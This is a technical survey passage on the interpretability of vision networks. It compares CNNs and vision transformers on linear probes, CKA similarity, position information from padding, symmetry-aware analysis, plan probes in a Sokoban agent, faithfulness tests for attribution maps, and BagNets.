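If locality does make features clearer, convolution might help indirectly, because its filters cover only a small neighbourhood. But a transformer can also learn local features through training. DINOv3, whose training objective explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher in localisability than DINOv2, which has a similar design. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best. A more direct test would be to train the same transformer with and without that part of the objective, and a CNN on the same data.

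## Are concepts easier to read out of structured networks with probes?

Tests of single units and SAE features depend on someone recognising what a set of photographs has in common. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen activations, avoid this step because the researcher chooses a property in advance and labels images for it. However, a probe can only detect properties that someone thought to label.

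### What a probe's score means

A linear probe on a layer with activations h computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p contains a probability for each class, W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. If the probe does well on new images, researchers call the information linearly available, though the network may still make no use of it. A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may store the property in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

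A high score can also come from the probe's capacity to learn. A linear probe with d inputs can almost always fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 training examples. Researchers therefore use control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. For example, they might divide 100 kinds of object into two groups at random and train a probe to tell the groups apart. Suppose this probe classifies 85% of new images correctly, and a probe for "animal" classifies 88% correctly. The network evidently distinguishes the 100 kinds well, but the scores give little evidence that it represents animals as a group.

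Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. An untrained CNN can do surprisingly well, because filters followed by a ReLU turn pixels into quantities that are more useful to a probe. For example, suppose the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, differ, where each is either black (0) or white (1). No weighted sum of the two pixels can separate pairs that differ from pairs that match. But if one filter computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, their outputs after a ReLU add up to 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match. An untrained layer with many random filters probably has some that roughly resemble these. Convolution applies them at every position and pooling combines the results, so a probe on an untrained network could estimate how much fine texture an image contains.

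Recognising objects takes more than an untrained architecture. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used HMAX, a neuroscience model that does no learning, as a baseline. A linear probe on HMAX was right 13.7% of the time on 100 ImageNet categories, where guessing would give 1%. A probe on one of the paper's trained ResNet-50s reached 70.3%. HMAX has hand-designed filters instead of random ones, so an untrained ResNet might score differently.

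### Where information sits in ResNets and ViTs

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared two ResNets with four ViTs, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Layers differ in their number of units, so the researchers could not match them unit by unit. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same images. If X contains one layer's activations, with a row for each image, then K = XXᵀ is a table of how similar each pair of images is in that layer. Let L be the same table for the other layer. Then

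CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC centres both tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products, apart from a constant factor. A score of 1 means that the two layers arrange the images in the same way. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the score, so CKA can't show whether features line up with single units. It also can't show that a probe trained on one layer would work on another.

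The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with early layers quite different from late ones. The ViTs' layers were much more alike throughout. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half roughly the next third. The ViT's last layers had no close match in the ResNet, probably because they mainly process the classification token.

Some of this comes directly from the architecture. Skip connections, which add each step's input to its output, make the ViT's layers alike. When Raghu and colleagues retrained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. Removing them from a middle block also lowered performance by 4%.

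Training data affected what the early layers of ViTs learned. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, some attention heads in the lowest layers drew mostly on nearby patches, while others drew on the whole image. The local heads' output was most similar to that of a ResNet's early layers. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that the match between ViT and ResNet layers also changes a lot when the training set is small, so the pattern Raghu and colleagues found is not a fixed property of the two designs.

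An analyst needs late layers that preserve location to find where a concept occurs in an image. Raghu and colleagues compared each position's vector in the final block with every patch of the input image. In the ViT, vectors for interior patches were most similar to the input patch at the same position, while each position's vector in the ResNet was about equally similar to a broad area of the image.

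Pooling explains at least part of the difference in localisation. The ResNet averages all positions before classifying, whereas the standard ViT uses a classification token. When the researchers trained a ViT with averaging instead of the token, it also lost much of its localisation. Convolution may still contribute, since its windows increasingly overlap with depth.

Their linear probes, trained on only ten images per ImageNet class, support this explanation. The probes classified images well from the vector at a single late-layer position in the ResNet and in the ViT with averaging, but poorly in the standard ViT. In the highest layers of the ViT with averaging, one position's vector was about as useful as all of them combined. Averaging seems to make every position represent the whole image, while a classification token lets each position keep representing its own patch. Which network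 is easier to read depends on whether the analyst wants to know what is in the picture or where it is. This difference may not be as clear in every ViT, because the one that Ghiasi and colleagues tested could usually classify an image from a single patch.

When the probes used all positions together, the larger ViTs did much better than the ResNets in the middle layers, even though all the networks were trained on JFT-300M. The early ResNet layers may have been at a disadvantage because they have fewer channels, but giving their probes more inputs helped very little. For the two largest ViTs, probe accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher after training on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet alone. The probes were trained on ten images per class, so they also test how well a classifier can learn from a layer with few examples. This favours networks in which images of the same class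 are already close together.

### ResNets and ViTs with the same training

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on the same 64 million video frames from head-mounted cameras. The networks learned, without labels, to give similar representations to different versions of the same frame. In another condition, they cropped each frame around the point where the wearer was probably looking, and the networks also learned to give similar representations to frames a few seconds apart. They later added a ConvNeXt. The table gives the average accuracy of linear probes on several datasets. The fine-grained datasets require telling apart, for example, car models or flower species.

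| Task | Training images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Whole frames | 45.7% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| Broad categories | Crops around the gaze | 46.9% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Fine-grained categories | Whole frames | 33.8% | 28.4% | 50.6% |
| Fine-grained categories | Crops around the gaze | 38.4% | 46.1% | 51.6% |

On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, the ResNet and the ViT trained on whole frames both scored about 49.5%. The ViT's advantage is mostly in fine distinctions, and convolution is unlikely to be the whole reason for it. The change in training raised ConvNeXt's score on the fine-grained tasks by almost 18 points, to within six points of the ViT's. The ViT is also several times larger than the ResNet, and the researchers trained the two with different optimisers.

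They also tested whether objects that often occur together, such as cats and couches, have similar representations. They counted how often pairs of objects appear in the same photograph in COCO, a labelled image collection, and converted the counts into a vector for each object. They used CKA to compare these vectors with each network's average activations for pictures of the objects. After training on whole frames, the ViT scored 0.453 and the ResNet 0.315. The ViT was already strongly aligned with the co-occurrence vectors in layers 6 to 8 of 12, while the ResNet reached a comparable level only in deeper layers. The pattern was the same with two other image collections.

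This is a similarity score, not a probe result, and a higher score doesn't necessarily make a network easier to read. If cats and couches have similar representations because both appear in living rooms, a probe may find it harder to tell them apart. The HMAX baseline scored only about 0.08 below the ResNet trained on gaze crops, less than the gap between the ResNet and the ViT, so much of the ResNet's alignment may require no learning.

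### Position in a network that should ignore it

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, showed that a CNN's activations contain information about absolute position, even though convolution applies the same filters everywhere. They froze two CNNs trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a single 3×3 convolution to turn their activations into a map of horizontal position. The target map was the same for every image, so recognising the content could not help. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the output and the target was 0.74 for VGG and 0.93 for the ResNet. The same readout trained directly on the images had a correlation of 0.01. For a completely black image, the ResNet's correlation was 0.99.

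The position information comes largely from zero padding. Most CNNs surround each layer's input with zeros so that the output keeps its size. For example, if a filter adds each value to its two neighbours in a row of seven identical positive pixels, the sums are smaller at the two ends, where one neighbour is a zero.

| Stage | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
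| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The filter is untrained, but after three layers you can tell from each value how far it is from the nearest end. An asymmetric filter would also distinguish left from right. The edge effect moves inwards by one position per layer, which fits the finding that position was easier to recover from deeper layers. The correlation was 0.10 for VGG's first block and 0.66 for its fifth.

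Islam and colleagues tested the explanation by removing padding and by adding it. Removing it from VGG, without retraining the network, lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, but this could have disrupted the network in other ways. The reverse test avoids that problem. Adding one ring of zeros to the readout that worked directly on images raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.27, and adding two raised it to 0.40. In a larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that CNNs without padding cannot encode position, and that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

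These readouts alone don't show that a network uses position. The 2020 study provided better evidence by training networks from scratch to label every pixel of a photograph. The overlap between predicted and correct regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. The difference may not be due to position alone, since a network without padding also loses some of its map at every layer.

An analyst who believes that the convolutional prior keeps position information out of a CNN's activations can misread a probe. For example, a probe for "sky" could score well by detecting only that a position is near the top of the image. Testing the probe on upside-down photographs would expose the mistake, but the analyst would have little reason to try this.

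### Symmetries that hide the structure

Built-in symmetry can also make a clear representation look disordered. An equivariant network represents the same object differently for every orientation or ordering in which it appears. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, point out that ordinary distances between such representations are then misleading. The meaningful distance is the smallest one over all the transformations g in the symmetry group:

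d(z₁, z₂) = min ‖z₁ − g·z₂‖

Suppose a representation has two numbers and a symmetry under which swapping them doesn't change the object they represent. Object A may appear as (1, 5) or (5, 1), and object B as (2, 4) or (4, 2). The two versions of A are 5.7 apart, but each is only 1.4 from a version of B. A linear probe can't separate the objects, because all four points lie on a straight line in the order A, B, B, A, and no single cut puts both versions of A on one side and both versions of B on the other. If the analyst first sorts each pair into ascending order, A is always (1, 5) and B is always (2, 4), and a linear probe can separate them.

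Hansen and colleagues used the same sorting step on a network that represents molecules and is equivariant to the order of their atoms. In plots of the raw representation, molecules with similar chemical properties were scattered at random. After sorting, clear patterns appeared, and a molecule's nearest neighbours predicted its properties more accurately. Sorting doesn't work for rotation, so for a rotation-equivariant classifier of handwritten digits they used random projections whose output doesn't change under rotation. These also revealed groups that were not visible in the raw activations.

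Ordinary networks can have the same problem. A CNN that had learned to handle rotation from rotated training images gave similarly muddled plots when the test digits were at random angles, and well-separated ones when they were upright. When a symmetry is built in, the analyst at least knows which transformations to remove. Tools can also be designed around the symmetry. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on images of simple shapes, probes trained on features from SAEs designed to respect a symmetry consistently outperformed those trained on features from ordinary SAEs.

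### Plans on a Sokoban board

A convolutional prior clearly helped in a study of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. Because the player can't pull boxes, a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether an agent with no built-in planning procedure had learned to plan. The agent's three main layers are convolutional, and they are also recurrent, meaning they keep a memory from one step to the next. Each layer's memory has 32 channels and the same 8×8 shape as the board.

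The researchers guessed that the agent stored its plans square by square. They gave each square one of five labels for the agent's future movements: it would next enter the square moving up, down, left or right, or it would never enter it again. A second set of five labels recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would.

The matching grids make the probes very small. A layer's memory contains 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, so a probe on the whole map needs 2,048 weights per class, or 10,240 for five classes. A probe on one square needs 32 weights per class, or 160 in total. The same 160 weights work for all 64 squares, whereas separate whole-map probes for every square would need 655,360. Sharing the weights also means that each board provides 64 training examples, though they are not independent. With so few weights, the probe is less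 likely to be computing the plan itself.

Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which is high only when a probe finds most cases of a class with few false alarms. They averaged it over the five labels so that the common label "never" would not dominate. For the agent's movements, the average was 0.85 in the last layer, compared with 0.23 for a baseline probe given only the contents of the square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input raised the last-layer score only to 0.90, but doubled the baseline score to 0.46. Most of the information about a square's future is therefore stored at that square.

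To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers changed it. A probe has a vector of weights wₖ for each label k, and they added this vector to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. They also tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route than necessary.

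| Layer | Probe score for box pushes (F1) | Longer box route, probe's vectors | Longer box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors worked better than random ones in every layer, so the plans do affect what the agent does. But the intervention did not work best in the layer where the probe was most accurate. In a nine-layer version of the agent, box interventions were also much more successful at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8. A plan may be readable in several layers while only one of them changes it, so someone who used probe accuracy alone to find where planning happens could choose the wrong layer.

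The small single-square probes depended on a good guess about how the agent stores its plans. The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its next ten moves as a list, using probes that read the whole map. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

Sokoban suits this method unusually well. The agent received the board as a grid of symbols, the rules involve only neighbouring squares, and no layer in the agent's memory changed the size of the grid. Bush and colleagues expect single-square probes to fail on many agents made of fully connected layers, which would need probes on all of a layer's activations. They found similar localised plans in a ResNet agent, but it was also convolutional and had no pooling. A transformer with one vector per square would allow equally small probes, and the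 standard ViTs that Raghu and colleagues studied preserved location up to the final block. The useful prior here may therefore be a grid preserved through the layers, which convolution provides only if pooling doesn't remove it.

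## Are attribution maps more faithful on convolutional networks?

The probes in the Sokoban study could be small because every layer kept the shape of the board. Attribution maps, which are meant to show which image regions influenced an output, often rely on a similar grid inside the network. Researchers developed several of the best-known methods for CNNs, where the maps tend to look tidy. However, convolution can produce a tidy map even in a network that has learned nothing. Tests of faithfulness that include both CNNs and transformers give conflicting results.

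### What each method reads

The simplest map is the gradient of a class score. If S(x) is the network's score for the class on image x, the map is

G(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry of the gradient shows how much the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. This works on both CNNs and transformers, but the maps are usually noisy. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real and blank images.

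Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through a ReLU. Let a be the activation of a unit and r the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. An ordinary gradient passes r further back only if a is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires r to be positive:

r′ = r if a > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

The resulting maps are much sharper. The rule assumes ReLU units, so it doesn't apply directly to standard ViTs, which use a smoother function called GELU.

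Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel Aₖ is a small grid. It averages the gradient over all Z positions of a channel to get the channel's weight, then adds up the weighted channels at each position p:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

M(p) = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aₖ(p) )

The method therefore needs a late layer that still has a spatial grid, and its maps cannot be finer than that grid. In a ResNet-50 given a 448×448 image, the grid is 14×14, so each cell corresponds to a 32×32-pixel block.

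Attention rollout is designed for ViTs. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer l to get a matrix Āₗ, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

R = Âₗₐₛₜ · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Âₗ = ½Āₗ + ½I

The classification token's row of R gives a weight for each patch. The class doesn't appear in this formula, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same. Rollout also doesn't account for the content that attention moves, so a patch can receive a large weight even if its value vector counts against the prediction.

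A successor corrects for both problems. As Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, describe it, the method replaces Âₗ with

Bₗ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ ρₗ)⁺

where ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and ρₗ is a relevance score that the method obtains by passing the class score back through the network layer by layer. The superscript + means that negative products become zero. *SkipPLUS* (2024) offers another way to combine information across a ViT's layers while limiting the influence of noisy ones.

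### How local connections redraw the image

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable picture from a network with random weights. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a simple CNN with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Consider a single image patch y. Its contribution to the map is a sum over the filters wᵢ that responded to it, each multiplied by its output weight vᵢ if that weight is positive:

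s(y) = Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ · y > 0]

The last bracket is 1 if the filter responded and 0 if it did not. The filters point in random directions, but those that respond to y all lean towards it. When there are many of them, their other components cancel out, and the average is

E( w · [w · y > 0] ) = (c/√2π) · y/‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights. The average filter is therefore a copy of the patch, apart from its overall strength. Together, the copies redraw the image. This happens whichever class the map is supposed to explain. An ordinary gradient includes the negative output weights as well, so the copies cancel and only noise remains.

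Locality matters because small patches are easier to copy. A 3×3 colour patch contains 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues calculate that around a thousand filters are enough to copy it accurately. In their experiments, a random CNN with 256 filters of size 7×7 produced a recognisable picture of a cat. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise, since each unit took all 150,528 numbers in the image as input. Even with a smaller 64×64 image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network did worse than a CNN with 64 filters. The argument depends only on having many filters for each small patch, not on weight sharing.

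Training makes the maps more selective but not specific to a class. In a trained VGG-16, some patches no longer activate the filters and disappear from the map, which makes the network appear to have picked out the important parts. The map hardly changed, however, when Nie and colleagues computed it for a different class. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

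Convolution can also give ordinary gradients a misleading structure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In an even region, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some may switch off, changing the gradient.

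The effect appears in one dimension when the filter (−1, 3, −1) is applied to a row of pixels that are all 1 up to some point and all 10 after it.

| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient stands out only at the edge, even though the filter is untrained and the network has no task. Edges in a photograph often coincide with the outline of the main object, so a viewer may mistake a map of the gradient for an explanation.

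Untrained CNNs favour natural-looking images in another sense too. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) used a CNN that generates images instead of classifying them. The network T turns a fixed random input z into an image, and training adjusts its weights θ to match a single damaged photograph y:

minimise ‖T_θ(z) − y‖²

If training stops early enough, the output is a cleaner version of the photograph, even though the network has never seen another image. According to *DeepRED* (2019), the method removed noise almost as well as the established algorithm CBM3D, and it increased resolution much better than simple interpolation, though less well than networks trained for that task. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) helps explain this by showing that a convolutional generator fits a natural image much faster than it fits noise. The same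 is true of a simpler generator with fixed spatial filters, so the preference doesn't depend on learning those filters.

These generators show how much image structure a network's design alone can supply. Adebayo and colleagues cite the result for this reason, and warn that an explanation may reflect the architecture instead of what the network has learned. The result is not direct evidence against any attribution map, because the generators are a different kind of network from the classifiers that attribution methods explain.

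### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input, and comparing each new map with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change substantially. The main experiment used Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, which they randomised in 17 stages.

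Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation did not, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation, but the map's pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, which puts the image into the map whatever the gradient is.

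In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Guided backpropagation also failed on small fully connected networks, so convolution isn't the only possible cause. This failure is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory, because the images had only 784 pixels and a network needs fewer units to reconstruct a small image.

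Passing the test proves little, since a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass. A method may also fail partly because of the images used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of an untrained network, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

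This result is compatible with the earlier ones. A network's trained filters determine which patches remain in a guided backpropagation map, and networks trained on different tasks have different filters. The map can therefore depend on the network's task and still fail to distinguish between two classes in the same network.

Transformers can pass the randomisation test too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer designed to give patch-level explanations, and the maps before and after randomisation had little in common. But the test can't rank architectures, because it checks only whether a map depends on the weights.

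### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness more directly by changing the image. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, according to the map, and tracks the probability P of the predicted class. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(image without its top fraction f) df

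Insertion = ∫₀¹ P(only the top fraction f) df

A faithful map should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score, because the pixels it ranks first are the ones the network relies on.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used these tests to check whether a method works better when it suits the architecture. They trained two CNNs and two transformers to recognise nine patterns in maps showing where the faulty chips are on semiconductor wafers. They used Grad-CAM for the CNNs and attention rollout for one transformer, a ViT. Rollout doesn't apply to the other transformer, Swin, because it computes attention within small windows and has no classification token. But Swin's last stage has a spatial grid, so they could use Grad-CAM.

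They also applied RISE to all four networks. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and gives more importance to regions that tend to be visible when the network is confident. It doesn't need access to the network's internals. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better).

| Network | Method suited to the network, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Method suited to the network, pixels blurred |
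|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules (CNN) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121 (CNN) | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

In the first column, the ViT's maps look far more faithful than the CNNs'. The ranking was the same in all three training runs. The ViT was less accurate than the CNNs, and a less confident network can get a lower deletion score for that reason alone. However, low confidence would also reduce the insertion score, and the ViT's was the highest, at 0.69 compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the others.

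A more likely problem is resolution. The wafer images are 64×64 pixels, and Swin's final grid at that size is 2×2, so Grad-CAM can distinguish four regions. ResNets normally shrink an image by the same factor. The ViT used patches of 4×4 pixels, so rollout could rank 256 regions. Jia and colleagues also found that the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer. The CNNs' poor scores may therefore be due more to using Grad-CAM on small images than to convolution.

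The RISE results support this, since the difference between architectures nearly disappears when all four networks are explained with the same method. RISE has an advantage in this test because it sets pixels to zero, as the test does, but that advantage applies to every network.

The ranking changes if the test blurs pixels instead of setting them to zero. With blurring, a CNN comes first and the two transformers come last (third column). Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero is a natural way to remove a fault. Blurring a compact group of faults may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Neither choice is neutral, so any claim that one architecture has more faithful maps has to include how the test removes pixels.

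Jia and colleagues then repeated the comparison on photographs of manufactured objects, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and a single training run. The photographs come with outlines of the real defects, so the researchers could also measure how well the maps overlapped with those outlines.

| Network | Deletion score, method suited to the network | Deletion score, RISE | Overlap with the defect, method suited to the network |
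|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

This time the ViT has the worst deletion score with the method that suits it, and the networks no longer score similarly with RISE. But the ViT's maps match the defects best, so an inspector judging by eye would probably trust them most, even though they did worst in the deletion test.

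### Networks that accept partial evidence

Deletion scores also depend on how a network combines evidence. Suppose one network classifies an image as a bird with 90% confidence if either the head or the wing is visible, and another reaches that confidence only if both are. A map that correctly ranks the head first will score poorly on the first network, because deleting the head doesn't lower the confidence while the wing is still visible.

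Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches. They searched for the smallest sets of patches that gave at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blurred. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still gave at least half the original confidence. A high count means that confidence declines gradually as patches are removed.

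The number of such subsets per image varied widely among both CNNs and transformers, although the first results seemed to separate the two. An older CNN, ResNet-50, had about 297, and Swin, a transformer, had 7,268. ConvNeXt, also a CNN, had 5,360. DeiT, a transformer, had 2,408 when trained in the usual way and only 468 when it also learned to imitate a CNN, so training alone could change the count fivefold.

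To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of ConvNeXt and Swin with smaller filters or attention windows, then changed the type of normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in older CNNs, rescales each channel separately. Layer normalisation, standard in transformers, rescales all channels together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups.

| Network | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
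|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with 3×3 filters | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin with smaller windows | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the count by 78% in both networks, whereas the smaller filters and windows had cut it by only about 40%. Accuracy did not fall. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction, so losing the patches that activate them has a large effect.

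The counts are hard to compare between sets of different sizes, because larger sets have many more subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has 62. Differences in set size can't explain the result for ConvNeXt, where the average set had about 6.5 patches with either kind of normalisation. The number of sufficient sets per image also stayed the same, at 9.3. The experiment therefore shows that batch normalisation makes a network less tolerant of missing evidence, but not that it gives ConvNeXt more ways to recognise an object.

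This is the best-controlled comparison of architectures here, and it suggests that normalisation may partly explain any difference in deletion scores between an older CNN and a transformer. Most discussions of convolution and attention leave normalisation out.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a map made for one network works on another. They rescaled the insertion scores by each network's confidence on the full and blurred images, so that networks with different confidence levels were easier to compare. Maps from older CNNs worked well on every type of network, but maps from ConvNeXt worked less well on older CNNs. The newer networks probably use features that the older ones don't, so maps of the same photograph can differ between networks and still be faithful.

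*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids indirect tests like these by using networks with hand-set weights. In one network, certain inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. The softmax cancels this out, so the correct attribution for those inputs is zero, and a method that highlights them is wrong. However, a hand-built network may not behave much like a trained one. Another solution is to design a network whose own computation supplies the attribution map, as BagNets and B-cos networks do.

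### Agreement with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps with recordings of where people looked, which measures the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a ViT and Vision Mamba, which reads image patches as a sequence and updates a memory as it goes. None of the networks saw the gaze recordings during training.

The recordings came from 25 non-experts learning to tell birds apart, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people looking freely at faces. The table gives the average correlation between the attribution maps and the gaze maps on test images. Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but weights each channel by its effect on the network's confidence instead of its gradient.

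| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ViT, gradient-based successor to rollout | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

The CNN's maps agree best with human gaze on birds and faces. But each architecture uses a different attribution method, so the difference may come from the architecture or the method. On X-rays, switching methods on the same ResNet raised the correlation by 0.20, while the ResNet with Grad-CAM and the ViT had almost the same correlation. Grad-CAM may also benefit from being blurry, because the gaze maps are smoothed too. A broad patch over a bird's head will match them better than a detailed map that marks only the beak.

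Other measures of agreement rank the models differently. On X-rays, Vision Mamba scored highest on overlap between its attribution map and the radiologist's gaze map (0.82 out of 1), although the two were uncorrelated. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right region but not the right emphasis within it. But a map spread almost evenly over the whole image could also produce high overlap without correlation, because it would cover everything the radiologist looked at.

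The measures also give conflicting results on the effect of training. Training all of the ViT's weights on X-rays, instead of only its classification token and final layer, raised accuracy from 73.8% to 81.3%. Overlap with the radiologist's gaze fell from 0.65 to 0.48, but the correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.16.

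## What is gained when a network's output is built as a sum of readable parts?

An attribution map made after training is an estimate of what influenced the output, and researchers have no sure way to check it. Some networks make this estimate unnecessary by calculating each class score as a sum with one term for each part of the image, so the terms account for the score exactly. But an exact breakdown can still be hard to understand, and the units inside the network may be no easier to interpret than those in other networks.

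### Evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNets, which classify an image from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. The name refers to an older approach, "bag of features", which counted how often certain local patterns occurred in an image, much as one might sort documents by counting their words. A BagNet's score for class c is

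S_c(x) = (1/P) Σ w_c · h(x_p)

where x_p is the patch at position p, P is the number of patches, h is a deep network that turns a patch into 2,048 numbers, and w_c contains the weights for the class. Each term is the evidence from one patch, and the network simply averages them.

A BagNet is almost the same as a ResNet-50, except that 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones, so each final unit depends on a patch of the image at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, which matches AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. The best of the older bag-of-features models had reached about 75%. BagNets shrink the image less than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, which makes them slower, at about 155 images per second compared with 570.

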